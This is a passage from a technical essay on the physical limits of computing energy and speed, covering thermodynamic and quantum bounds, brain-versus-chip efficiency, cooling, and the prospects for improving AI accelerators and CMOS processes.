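Forethought's estimate also includes no energy for moving data. This is physically possible because moving a bit does not erase it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 online essay, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. A chip's ordinary wires, by contrast, lose all their charging energy as heat. Optical and superconducting links are closer to the ideal, but a machine that used no energy to move data would be quite different from any current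 chip.

### The energy needed for reliability

A bit also has to survive random thermal motion. In a simple switch, an energy barrier separates the two states, and now and then an electron picks up enough heat to cross it by accident. The probability of such an error is

p = exp(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier. Every extra 2.3 kT makes errors ten times rarer.

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, used this formula to find how low the barrier can be. Setting p = ½, where the two states are indistinguishable, and solving for E gives kT ln 2. This equals the Landauer limit but describes a different quantity. Their result is the height of a barrier too low to hold any information, while the Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, regardless of how high the barrier was.

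A useful switch needs a much higher barrier. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury, in *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, calculate that about 25 kT gives an error probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which keeps the chance of a failure among 300 million devices near 0.1%. But this allows each device only one chance to fail, and a processor's transistors get billions of chances every second. For a chip like the H100, the calculation runs as follows:

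1. With 8 × 10¹⁰ transistors, 10% of them active and a 1.8-gigahertz clock, the chip makes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ switches per second.
2. In a year of 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, it makes 4.5 × 10²⁶ switches.
3. To average one error a year, p must be 2.2 × 10⁻²⁷.
4. The barrier must therefore be kT ln(1/p), or 61 kT.

The barrier is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 90 times the Landauer limit. It barely depends on the target error rate, because it varies with the logarithm of the error probability p. Allowing one error per second would lower the barrier to 44 kT, and limiting 40,000 such chips to one error a year in total would raise it to 72 kT.

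If every switch in the H100 turned its 61 kT into heat, the chip would use 3.7 watts. It draws 700 watts, so preventing errors from thermal noise accounts for about half a percent of its power.

A CMOS gate needs more energy than this simple switch. Thermal noise makes its output voltage fluctuate with a variance of kT/C, and an error occurs when a fluctuation exceeds about half the supply voltage. For the same chip and target, the energy CV²/2 is about 230 kT. *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (2021) reports that the error rate of memory cells that draw a constant current falls exponentially with the square of the energy they dissipate, so at high power a small increase in energy greatly improves reliability.

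Most of the energy in a real gate has another cause. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury calculate that noise, speed and differences between transistors raise the supply voltage to about 1.1 volts, or 42 kT per electron. The gate must also move enough charge to operate the next gate, which brings the total energy to about 33,000 kT for the smallest inverter (a NOT gate) with a 45-nanometer gate length. This implies that each switch moves about 800 electrons. Their example uses an old technology, but it shows that the number of electrons contributes more to the total than the energy of each one.

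### Avoiding the cost of reliability

The simplest form of error correction, running three copies of every gate and taking a majority vote, uses more energy than the single 61 kT gate it replaces. It does allow lower barriers, because an error gets through only if two copies fail together. Each copy can therefore have a p of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes 31 kT. But the three copies use 94 kT in total, before counting the circuit that takes the vote.

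Error correction takes less overhead for stored and transmitted bits, where a few check bits can protect a long block. A chip can also tolerate some errors. A wrong final digit in one of the billions of multiplications behind a language model's answer would rarely matter, and allowing one error per billion switches lowers the barrier to 21 kT. Wrong memory addresses and instructions would matter, so a designer could lower the barrier only in parts of the chip, and the saving there would be only about threefold.

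Recovering the energy of the barrier would save much more. Frank and Edwards say thermal noise sets a strict lower bound on the energy a gate must use to switch, but find "no fundamental reason" why that energy has to become heat. The amount that becomes heat depends on how the switch moves. According to *Power dissipation in spintronic devices*, simply tilting a switch toward the desired state releases at least kT ln(1/p), while lowering and raising the barrier in a precise sequence can reduce the heat to kT ln 2. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) puts the practical minimum at about 2kT ln(1/p), or 123 kT in the example above, because the ideal sequence is complicated and needs exact timing.

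The table shows how these choices change the headroom above 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The middle column is for a circuit that recovers all its energy except the Landauer heat, and the last column is for one that loses 61 kT at every switch.

| Erasures or switches per 8-bit operation | Headroom at the Landauer limit | Headroom at 61 kT per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10, Forethought's estimate | 3.5 million (6.5 orders) | 39,000 (4.6 orders) |
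| 512, by the 8n² rule | 68,000 (4.8 orders) | 770 (2.9 orders) |
| 3,000, all transistors in a multiplier | 12,000 (4.1 orders) | 130 (2.1 orders) |

The table leaves out wires and memory, but it still shows that a thousandfold gain is far from the erasure limit under any of these counts, provided the circuits recover their energy. Circuits that lose 61 kT per switch would need to do each operation in fewer than about 400 switches to reach that gain. That may be possible for an FP8 multiplier, but it leaves little energy for the rest of the chip.

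### Counting the brain's operations

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so people often cite it as proof that far more efficient computing is possible. Testing that claim requires counting the brain's operations. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical spike to thousands of synapses, its connections with other neurons. Each synapse then raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount called the synapse's weight. The usual method is to count each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation, because its effect resembles the step in an artificial neural network that multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total.

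*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) assumes 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, each receiving an average of 0.7 spikes per second. Dividing the total number of spikes received per second by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 286 to 29 femtojoules per operation. The tenfold range comes entirely from the uncertainty in the number of synapses.

On these figures, accelerators (chips specialized for AI) have already reached the brain's efficiency or come close. Most of the 170 that Olin-Ammentorp surveyed fall short of the low estimate of 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit and 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed it. Rubin, at 9.7 trillion FP8 operations per joule, is at nearly three times the low estimate and 3.6 times below the high one. Using the high estimate, Frank and Edwards concluded that the H100 was about eight times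 less efficient than the brain. They put the chip at 253 femtojoules per FP8 operation, but their inputs of 700 watts and 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations per second give 177 femtojoules, which would narrow the gap to about six times.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips used less, at roughly two tokens per word. This comparison favors the chips because the brain also sees, hears and controls the body on the same 20 watts, and because the chips reach their low energy per word by serving many users at once. The models also do far fewer operations per word. By the synapse count, the brain performs 20 to 200 trillion operations in the time it takes to say one word, while a model with 100 billion weights needs about 0.4 trillion for two tokens. The chips could therefore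 use less energy per word even if each of their operations used more energy than a synapse's operation.

### Is the brain itself near a limit?

Some writers argue that evolution has already brought the brain close to the best that physics allows. If so, machines that merely match it would have little room left to improve. Jacob Cannell makes the most detailed case in the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, which concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of its thermodynamic limit. His argument has three parts:

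- A reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, which is 39 kT, and a wire must spend about this much on every nanometer that the bit travels. For the brain's wiring, this adds up to roughly 1 watt.
- A synapse works as an analog device that multiplies by moving charged particles. To match 8-bit precision, it needs about 100,000 of them at 0.1 electronvolts each, or 1.6 femtojoules. Over all synapses this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
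- Together these minimums amount to one or two watts, and the brain uses about ten by his estimate.

The result depends heavily on the assumed precision. In Cannell's model, each extra bit of precision multiplies the number of particles by about four. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse stores 4.7 bits, and at that precision the synapses' minimum energy would fall about a hundredfold. Cannell replies that precision varies between synapses and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy, so the average matters less.

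Others reject the assumption that these energies must become heat. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that, as with switches, a reliable bit needs a high barrier, but erasing it has to release only kT ln 2. It also points out that physics does not require multiplication to be analog, and estimates the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands in Cannell's analog model. In the comments, Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers that do not recover their energy, and accepted that he should say so more carefully. With that restriction, his claim no longer sets a limit for all computers.

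The brain is very inefficient compared with the erasure limit. At body temperature, its 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or at least ten million for every synaptic operation. A commenter quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* notes that each spike crossing a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then pump back. Open Philanthropy's report estimates that a single spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computing comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He notes that the nerves that tell a leg to kick use far more energy than a message of that length requires.

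The boldest claim in the other direction comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), which calculates that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reaches up to 79% of the Landauer limit. For both numbers to hold at 20 watts, each operation would have to erase about 850 bits on average. The estimate rests on simulations of small spheres of model neurons, often only five or ten, and on a theory of how such spheres might store and process information. Nobody has measured the brain computing that fast, and the rate is 60 times the top of Open Philanthropy's main range.

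### A synaptic event is not a FLOP

All of these comparisons count a spike at a synapse as one arithmetic operation, which Olin-Ammentorp himself calls reductive. A synapse also stores its own weight, changes it with experience, and responds differently depending on the timing of recent spikes. A computer would need several operations to imitate some of this, and might not need to imitate the rest.

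Open Philanthropy allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse. One FLOP covers adding the weight to the neuron's voltage, and 100 allows for more detailed models of how the synapse responds and learns. Combined with wider ranges for the number of synapses and their firing rates, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain, with a best guess of about 10¹⁵. At 20 watts, the best guess is equivalent to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, five times the baseline for current chips. The full range runs from one-twentieth of the baseline to 500 times the baseline.

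These numbers estimate how much arithmetic would be enough to imitate the brain, which may differ greatly from what the brain does. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020* (2020) records the physicist's view that "we are basically clueless about how the brain's computation works." Even the top of the range falls short of a thousandfold gain in arithmetic per joule, so the brain isn't proof that such a gain is possible. But the brain is so far from the erasure limit that its efficiency doesn't rule out the gain.

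The brain looks better against chips doing real work, because its 20 watts also cover reading the weights. In the B300 test described earlier, the whole chip used 48 to 137 picojoules per FLOP performed, depending on the number of users. That is 170 to 4,800 times the energy of one synaptic operation. Untuned software explains part of the gap, but much of it arises because a GPU has to fetch most of its weights from separate memory chips, while a synapse stores its weight where it uses it.

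## Limits on speed from quantum mechanics, light and heat removal

The Landauer limit and the barrier that keeps a bit reliable are both energies, and apart from the tiny extra heat of a fast erasure, neither depends on time. A machine could therefore operate at the energy limit and still be slow. Its speed depends on how quickly a single switch can change, how far signals have to travel between switches, and how fast heat can be removed.

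### How quickly a physical system can change

A bit has changed when a measurement could tell its new state from its old one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h/4E

to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore make at most 4E/h distinct changes per second.

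The proof is short. A quantum system can occupy several energy levels at once, and each level has a phase, an angle that turns at a rate proportional to the level's energy. The state changes as these phases drift apart. The overlap between the current and original states starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the two are orthogonal.

1. If level n has probability pₙ and energy Eₙ, the overlap after time t has a real part equal to the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h) and an imaginary part equal to minus the sum of pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h).
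2. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Setting x = 2πEₙt/h and adding up the levels shows that the real part is at least 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × the imaginary part.
4. At orthogonality both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1, and t is at least h/4E.

Older bounds used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. The spread can be large even when the average is small, so those bounds did not rule out very fast changes at almost no energy.

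The rate 4E/h applies to a system that alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states can reach only half that rate, or about 3 × 10³³ steps per second for each joule.

E is the energy the system holds while it changes, and this energy need not turn into heat. The table gives the theorem's maximum rate for three energies from earlier sections and compares each rate with the 1.83-gigahertz clock of NVIDIA's H100.

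| Energy held by one switch | Changes per second, at most | Multiple of the H100's clock |
|---|---|---|
| kT at room temperature | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 14,000 |
| 61 kT, the barrier for one error a year | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 830,000 |
| 48 attojoules, the H100's average per switch | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 160 million |

Even a switch with only kT of energy could run about ten thousand times faster than a present chip. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, attribute the slower speed of conventional electronics to the millions of electrons that each gate moves. Their figure of 0.1 femtofarads for a 5-nanometer transistor implies only about 400 electrons at 0.7 volts, though a gate has several transistors and must also charge its wires.

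### Bremermann's limit and the one-kilogram computer

In 1962 Hans Bremermann calculated a maximum rate at which matter can process information. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing this by Planck's constant, h, gives Bremermann's limit, 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. He based the limit on the uncertainty principle, and critics have objected that he misread the relation between energy and time.

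Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gave the calculation a more rigorous basis, the Margolus-Levitin theorem. His "ultimate laptop" weighs one kilogram, fills one liter and performs 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more gates does not change the total, because each gate slows down in proportion.

This number depends on much stronger assumptions than the theorem does. All of the laptop's mass must become energy that drives logic, which means that its memory resembles a plasma at 590 million kelvin, and its operator must control that plasma perfectly. Lloyd estimates that errors would overheat the machine unless they occurred in fewer than one in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, correcting them would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's output.

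He also gives a more useful figure for ordinary matter. If each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit, and the bits changed 10¹⁵ times a second through normal electromagnetic forces, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is nearly 10²¹ times the number of switches an H100 makes per second.

Physics also limits memory. The Bekenstein bound caps the information in a region at 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where R is the region's radius, E its energy and c the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-liter sphere, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop, based on how much information hot radiation can hold, is far lower, at 2 × 10³¹ bits. Both limits are far above what any foreseeable chip could store.

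### Does the theorem limit computing itself?

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. It limits computing speed only on the further assumption that every operation produces such a state. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, point out that this assumption holds for classical logic, where any two different strings of bits are orthogonal states. But a quantum gate can rotate the state by a tiny angle, and no comparable bound covers such gates. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, uses them to solve a problem on one quantum bit, or qubit, in less time than the theorem allows for classical hardware.

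Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, went further and designed a machine that runs an arbitrarily long program while passing through only about three orthogonal states. An ordinary computer is at one definite step of its program at any moment. Jordan's machine has a quantum clock that is spread over many steps at once, like a wave moving along a line on which each point stands for one more completed gate. The design works as follows:

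1. Take a program of G gates and add stretches of gates that do nothing at both ends.
2. Prepare a wave about G steps wide that lies entirely on the opening stretch, so that no real gate has run yet.
3. Let the wave slide along the line until nearly all of it lies on the closing stretch, where every real gate has run.

The wave is so wide that it overlaps heavily with its earlier position as it moves. When each gate runs is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the gates still run in the right order. As the program grows, the energy falls as 1/G² while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G, so gates per second per joule can rise without limit. In Jordan's worked example, the computation is finished at least 88% of the time when the final measurement is made.

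This refutes the claim that energy alone limits the speed of computation, but Jordan's gates get faster in absolute terms only if the forces between the qubits get stronger. He leaves open whether unlimited speed is possible when those forces are bounded, and whether the design could survive noise. Reilly and Lloyd, who still use the theorem as a cap on operations, say that quantum computers reach that cap when E stands for the energy of the interactions that apply the gates. By that measure, Jordan's machine has no evident advantage, because it gets faster only if its interactions get stronger.

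Jordan suggests that speed is limited again once qubits have a maximum density and signals have a maximum speed. If qubits are 0.3 nanometers apart, roughly the spacing of atoms, light takes 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between neighbors, which allows at most 10¹⁸ sequential gates per second.

Power also limits speed. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, analyzes how fast a machine can run on a given power if it passes through a new orthogonal state at each gate. If the part that triggers the gates behaves classically, the gate rate grows at most with the square root of the power, so a hundredfold increase in power gives at most a tenfold increase in speed. If that part is in a suitable quantum state, the rate can grow almost in proportion to the power, even when the data are ordinary bits. Woods proves mathematically that both kinds of machine can exist and that the cooling they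 need grows in proportion to their power. The results describe how speed scales at high power but do not give a maximum clock rate for a particular chip.

A conventional chip stores a definite set of bits at the end of every clock cycle, so the Margolus-Levitin theorem applies to it. Such chips run far below the speed limit the theorem sets.

### How far a signal can travel

Light travels 16 centimeters in one cycle of a 1.83-gigahertz clock, and signals in cables and optical fibers travel at about two-thirds of that speed. An H100 is about 3 centimeters across, so light could cross it several times in a cycle. At a thousand times the clock rate, light would travel only 0.16 millimeters per cycle. A square of that width holds about 2.6 million of the H100's transistors, far more than the few thousand a multiplier needs, but a signal would take many cycles to reach most of the chip.

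A very fast machine therefore has to be tiny or do many things at once without waiting for distant parts. Lloyd measures how parallel a machine must be by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time a bit takes to flip. For his laptop the ratio is about 10¹⁰, so each part would have to do billions of operations before a signal from the far side could reach it.

Language models are a demanding case because they generate tokens one after another. A machine a thousand times as fast as the B300 serving one user would have 2.15 microseconds for each token. If a model has 100 layers that run in sequence, and each layer requires one trip across the machine, each trip can take at most 21 nanoseconds, in which time light travels 6.4 meters. The machine would have to fit in a few racks, and there would be almost no time left for arithmetic or for network switches, which often add 100 nanoseconds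 or more each. The speed of light therefore rules out spreading such a model across a large building, but it doesn't rule out the speedup.

### Getting the heat out

An H100 turns 700 watts into heat on 8.14 square centimeters of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimeter. The same identity that ties speed to power works for each unit of area:

operations per second per cm² = heat per cm² × operations per joule

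A chip of the same size and efficiency that ran a thousand times faster would release 86 kilowatts per square centimeter, about 14 times the flux at the sun's surface. It would also draw 700 kilowatts, or a million amperes at 0.7 volts.

The sun can shed heat only by radiating it, but a chip can also pass heat to a moving liquid, so the heat flux of the sun's surface is not an upper limit for chips. Radiating 86 kilowatts per square centimeter would require a surface at about 11,000 kelvin. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford etched narrow channels into the back of a piece of silicon, pumped water through them and removed 790 watts per square centimeter. In 2020 a group at EPFL in Lausanne built the channels into the same piece of material as a power-conversion chip's transistors and removed 1,700 watts per square centimeter, about 20 times the H100's flux. Boiling water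 can carry away far more. In 1999 Issam Mudawar and Morris Bowers at Purdue reported removing 27,600 watts per square centimeter, more than four times the flux of the sun's surface, by forcing water at very high speed through thin metal tubes.

Those tubes didn't have to stay cool enough for transistors to work, which usually means below about 100 °C. Heat has to cross some silicon before it reaches the coolant, and the temperature drop across the silicon is the heat flux times the thickness, divided by silicon's conductivity of about 1.3 watts per centimeter per degree. Today's 86 watts per square centimeter cause a drop of 5 °C across a standard wafer 0.78 millimeters thick. At 86 kilowatts per square centimeter, the drop would be 5,000 °C. Thinning the silicon to 10 micrometers would reduce it to 66 °C, but that leaves almost no temperature difference to move heat from the silicon into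 the water. A thousandfold speedup at unchanged efficiency is therefore out of reach for a single flat chip.

### Stacking chips in three dimensions

Stacking shortens the distance that signals travel, which helps with the speed of light but makes cooling harder. If only the top of the stack touches the coolant, the heat of every layer has to leave through the same area. The lower layers also get hotter, because their heat has to pass through all the layers above them. With N layers, the bottom one is hotter than the top one by

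ΔT = q × r × N(N − 1)/2

where q is the heat flux from one layer and r is the thermal resistance between neighboring layers. The table uses the H100's flux and a resistance of 0.04 °C per watt per square centimeter, roughly that of 50 micrometers of silicon plus 5 micrometers of glass-like insulation.

| Layers | Heat leaving the top, W/cm² | Bottom layer hotter than top by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0 °C |
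| 4 | 340 | 21 °C |
| 8 | 690 | 96 °C |
| 20 | 1,700 | 650 °C |

A stack of eight layers at full power would already be too hot at the bottom. Memory makers can stack 12 or more because each memory layer releases little heat.

Running liquid between the layers removes this problem by giving each layer its own cooled surface. A thousand H100-sized chips would fill a 10-centimeter cube as 82 layers, 1.2 millimeters apart. Light would cross the cube in less than one clock cycle. The cube would be a thousand times as fast as an H100 and use a thousand times the power, or 700 kilowatts. Removing the heat would take about 4 liters of water per second, warming by 40 °C. Such a machine is physically possible, although it would need fine channels in every layer and thousands of connections between layers that bypass the water.

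The approach stops working at larger sizes. As *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) explains, power has to enter a machine, and heat has to leave it, through its outer surface. Doubling a cube's width gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. Beyond some size, a conventional computer's speed can therefore grow only in proportion to its surface area, and the extra volume has to stay idle or store data. Machines that avoid erasing bits can gain more speed than this as they grow.

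A chip of fixed size reaches the heat limit first. Cooling at the level of the EPFL experiment would allow about 20 times the H100's operations per second, so a thousandfold speedup would also need about 50 times as many operations per joule.

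## How much conventional digital chips can still improve

Digital chips already perform far more than 50 times as many operations per joule as they once did. Whether they can improve by another factor of 50 depends on how much of the past gain came from changes that designers can make only once.

### Koomey's law

In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues estimated that the number of calculations computers performed per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.5 years since 1946 (abstract reprinted by Koomey in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*). Engineers now call this trend Koomey's law. Koomey later examined the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years, as he explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*.

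Koomey (2017), in *Our analysis of the electricity intensity of networks was published last month*, attributes the slowdown to voltage. Until about 2000, engineers shrank a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, as Robert Dennard of IBM had described in 1974. The energy of a switch is proportional to CV², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. Shrinking the dimensions and voltage to 70% cuts C to 70% and V² to 49%, which saves about two thirds of the energy per switch. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink saves only 30%.

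Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor conducts well once its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current still flows below it. At room temperature, that current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, and lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase leakage by as much as tenfold.

AI chips have improved faster than computers in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that leading chips doubled their FP16 operations per joule every two years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 20 years.

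### The last thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of where the speed of the company's chips came from. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
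|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| More silicon per chip | not counted | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the measured ratios of 1,015 and 5,076. But the K20X figure is for 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the work because half the weights are zero. Without skipping, the H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, and the gain is about 500-fold.

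Speed also grew faster than efficiency. Dally puts the B200's gain in operations per joule at 1,250 times over 12 years, a quarter of its gain in speed, so its power use must have risen fourfold. Number format and sparsity account for a combined factor of 64, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 20 times from everything else. That is a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the pace Koomey found for ordinary computers after 2000. AI chips thus improved faster largely because they used lower-precision numbers and skipped some calculations.

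Epoch AI, a source outside NVIDIA, similarly finds that raw operations per second on graphics chips rose about 20% a year, or sixfold in a decade, and that circuits specialized for matrix math and lower-precision arithmetic added further gains.

### Which gains designers can repeat

The gain from complex instructions is nearly exhausted. On an older 45-nanometer process, the arithmetic for an FP16 multiply-and-add used 1.5 picojoules, but fetching and decoding the instruction and collecting its inputs used about 30 more. A chip that handled one multiply-and-add per instruction therefore used 21 times as much energy as the arithmetic alone. NVIDIA's later chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, so the same 30 picojoules now accompany 160 picojoules of arithmetic. The total is only 1.2 times the arithmetic, so removing the remaining overhead would cut energy use by at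 most a factor of 1.2.

Number formats can shrink a little further. The factor of 16 between FP32 and 8-bit numbers follows from the rule that a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits. Dally's energy table supports this rule, since on the 45-nanometer process an FP32 multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules, 20 times as much as the 8-bit integer versions. Halving again to 4 bits gained less. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at exactly twice as many FP4 as FP8 operations per second, probably because storage and wiring shrink only in proportion to the bits. After FP4, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1. Together they would give a factor of 4 if each doubled the speed as the last one did, or 16 by the square rule, provided neural networks still worked.

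To make numbers with few bits more useful, Dally prefers to store their logarithms. Multiplying then only requires adding the logarithms, which takes a much smaller circuit. Adding is harder because the circuit must first convert the numbers back, but it can sum many products in groups and do the hard part of the conversion once per group. Logarithms also space the available values more evenly in relative terms. With 4 bits, the largest rounding error is 9% for a logarithmic format, 13% for a floating-point one and 33% for whole numbers.

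The speedup from sparsity depends on the model as much as on the chip. The H100 can skip two of every four weights, but only if someone has trained or pruned the model so that those weights are zero. Dally thinks models could work with even fewer nonzero weights. This seems difficult, because Rubin's advertised FP4 speed with skipping is 1.4 times its speed without it.

He expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency about tenfold in all. He also expects a gain of 10 to 100 times from smaller and more specialized models, which would make AI cheaper to run without making the hardware more efficient.

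### What new manufacturing processes add

Smaller transistors used to provide most of the progress. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's account of Dally's 2023 talk, attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold gain to the move from 28-nanometer to 5-nanometer manufacturing. Names such as "3-nanometer" no longer describe the size of any part of a transistor, and neighboring gates in that generation are about 48 nanometers apart.

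TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's AI chips, has published its plans through 2029. TSMC (2025) announced that chips made with its A14 process would use up to 30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed, or run up to 15% faster at the same power. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) collects figures for several processes. The table also includes a longer comparison from *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* (Hardwareluxx).

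| Process | Compared with | Claimed gain in efficiency | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 15–20% less power | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8–10% less power | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25–30% less power | 2028 |
| A12 | N3P | 2.3 times the operations per joule, for logic cells | 2029 |

The 2.3 figure includes improvements in both circuit design and manufacturing. N3P belongs to the same 3-nanometer generation as Rubin, so the figure is a fair guide to how much manufacturing advances over the next few years could improve today's best chips. The saving from A14 is smaller, at 23%, when compared with N2P, an improved version of N2. A13, which TSMC (2026) plans for 2029, is a version of A14 that takes up 6% less area.

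Over a longer period, efficiency improves slowly. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC baut weiter auf drei Säulen* reports that TSMC expects a 4.2-fold gain in efficiency from N7, which entered production in 2018, to A14 in 2028, with smaller gains toward the end. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every five years, and a thousandfold gain would take about half a century. Adding engineers is unlikely to speed this up much. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that developing a new process and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years.

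Efficiency gains in the newest chips also depend on low precision. At FP16, Rubin performs about 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule and the H100 1.4 × 10¹², a gain of 1.6 times in four years. At FP8, the gain is 3.4 times, close to the 3.8 times that 40% annual improvement would give. If Rubin draws the 2,300 watts that Tom's Hardware reported, both gains are about a fifth smaller.

If Dally's tenfold gain and TSMC's factor of 2.3 don't overlap, they multiply to about 23, roughly a fortieth of a thousandfold gain.

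### Official thousandfold targets

Governments have nevertheless made thousandfold improvements a goal. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims to make microelectronics 100 times more energy-efficient within ten years and 1,000 times within twenty. The Scaling Compute program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of 1,000.

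The twenty-year goal requires improvement of 41% a year, almost exactly the recent trend for AI chips. The ten-year goal requires 58% a year. The trend is weak support for either goal, because it includes the one-time gains from number formats and instructions. ARIA's target concerns cost, so a cheap chip that used as much energy as today's could achieve much of it.

Mamaluy and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Tennessee doubt that better digital switches could meet the Energy Department's goal, which they translate into 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. They start from the energy that whole systems use while working, which they put at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. That is far above Rubin's peak figure of 103 femtojoules per FP8 operation, which seems to nearly meet the goal already. By their figures, the arithmetic circuits alone take 0.1 to 5 picojoules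 for a multiplication and an addition, because each involves thousands of switches. They favor analog circuits that would replace those switches with a few movements of charge.

### Estimating the limit for CMOS

Roadmaps end in a few years, so they don't reveal where progress must stop. Ho and colleagues, then working with Epoch AI, estimated the most efficient CMOS processor that could ever exist. They added the energy of the transistors that switch during one FP4 operation to the energy of charging the wires between them:

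energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat released by one switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges one wire, with length L and capacitance C per meter, to the supply voltage V. Nobody knows the best achievable values, so each input is given as a range.

| Input | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
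| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They started their estimate of the energy per switch from the minimum barrier for storing a bit, kT ln 2, but gave its value as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT. The error does not affect the result, because they took their range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules from earlier studies. The optimistic end is only 7 kT, and a simple switch with a barrier that low would fail about once in 1,400 attempts. The pessimistic end is close to what a reliable CMOS gate needs. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum for dependable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, and calculate that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules.

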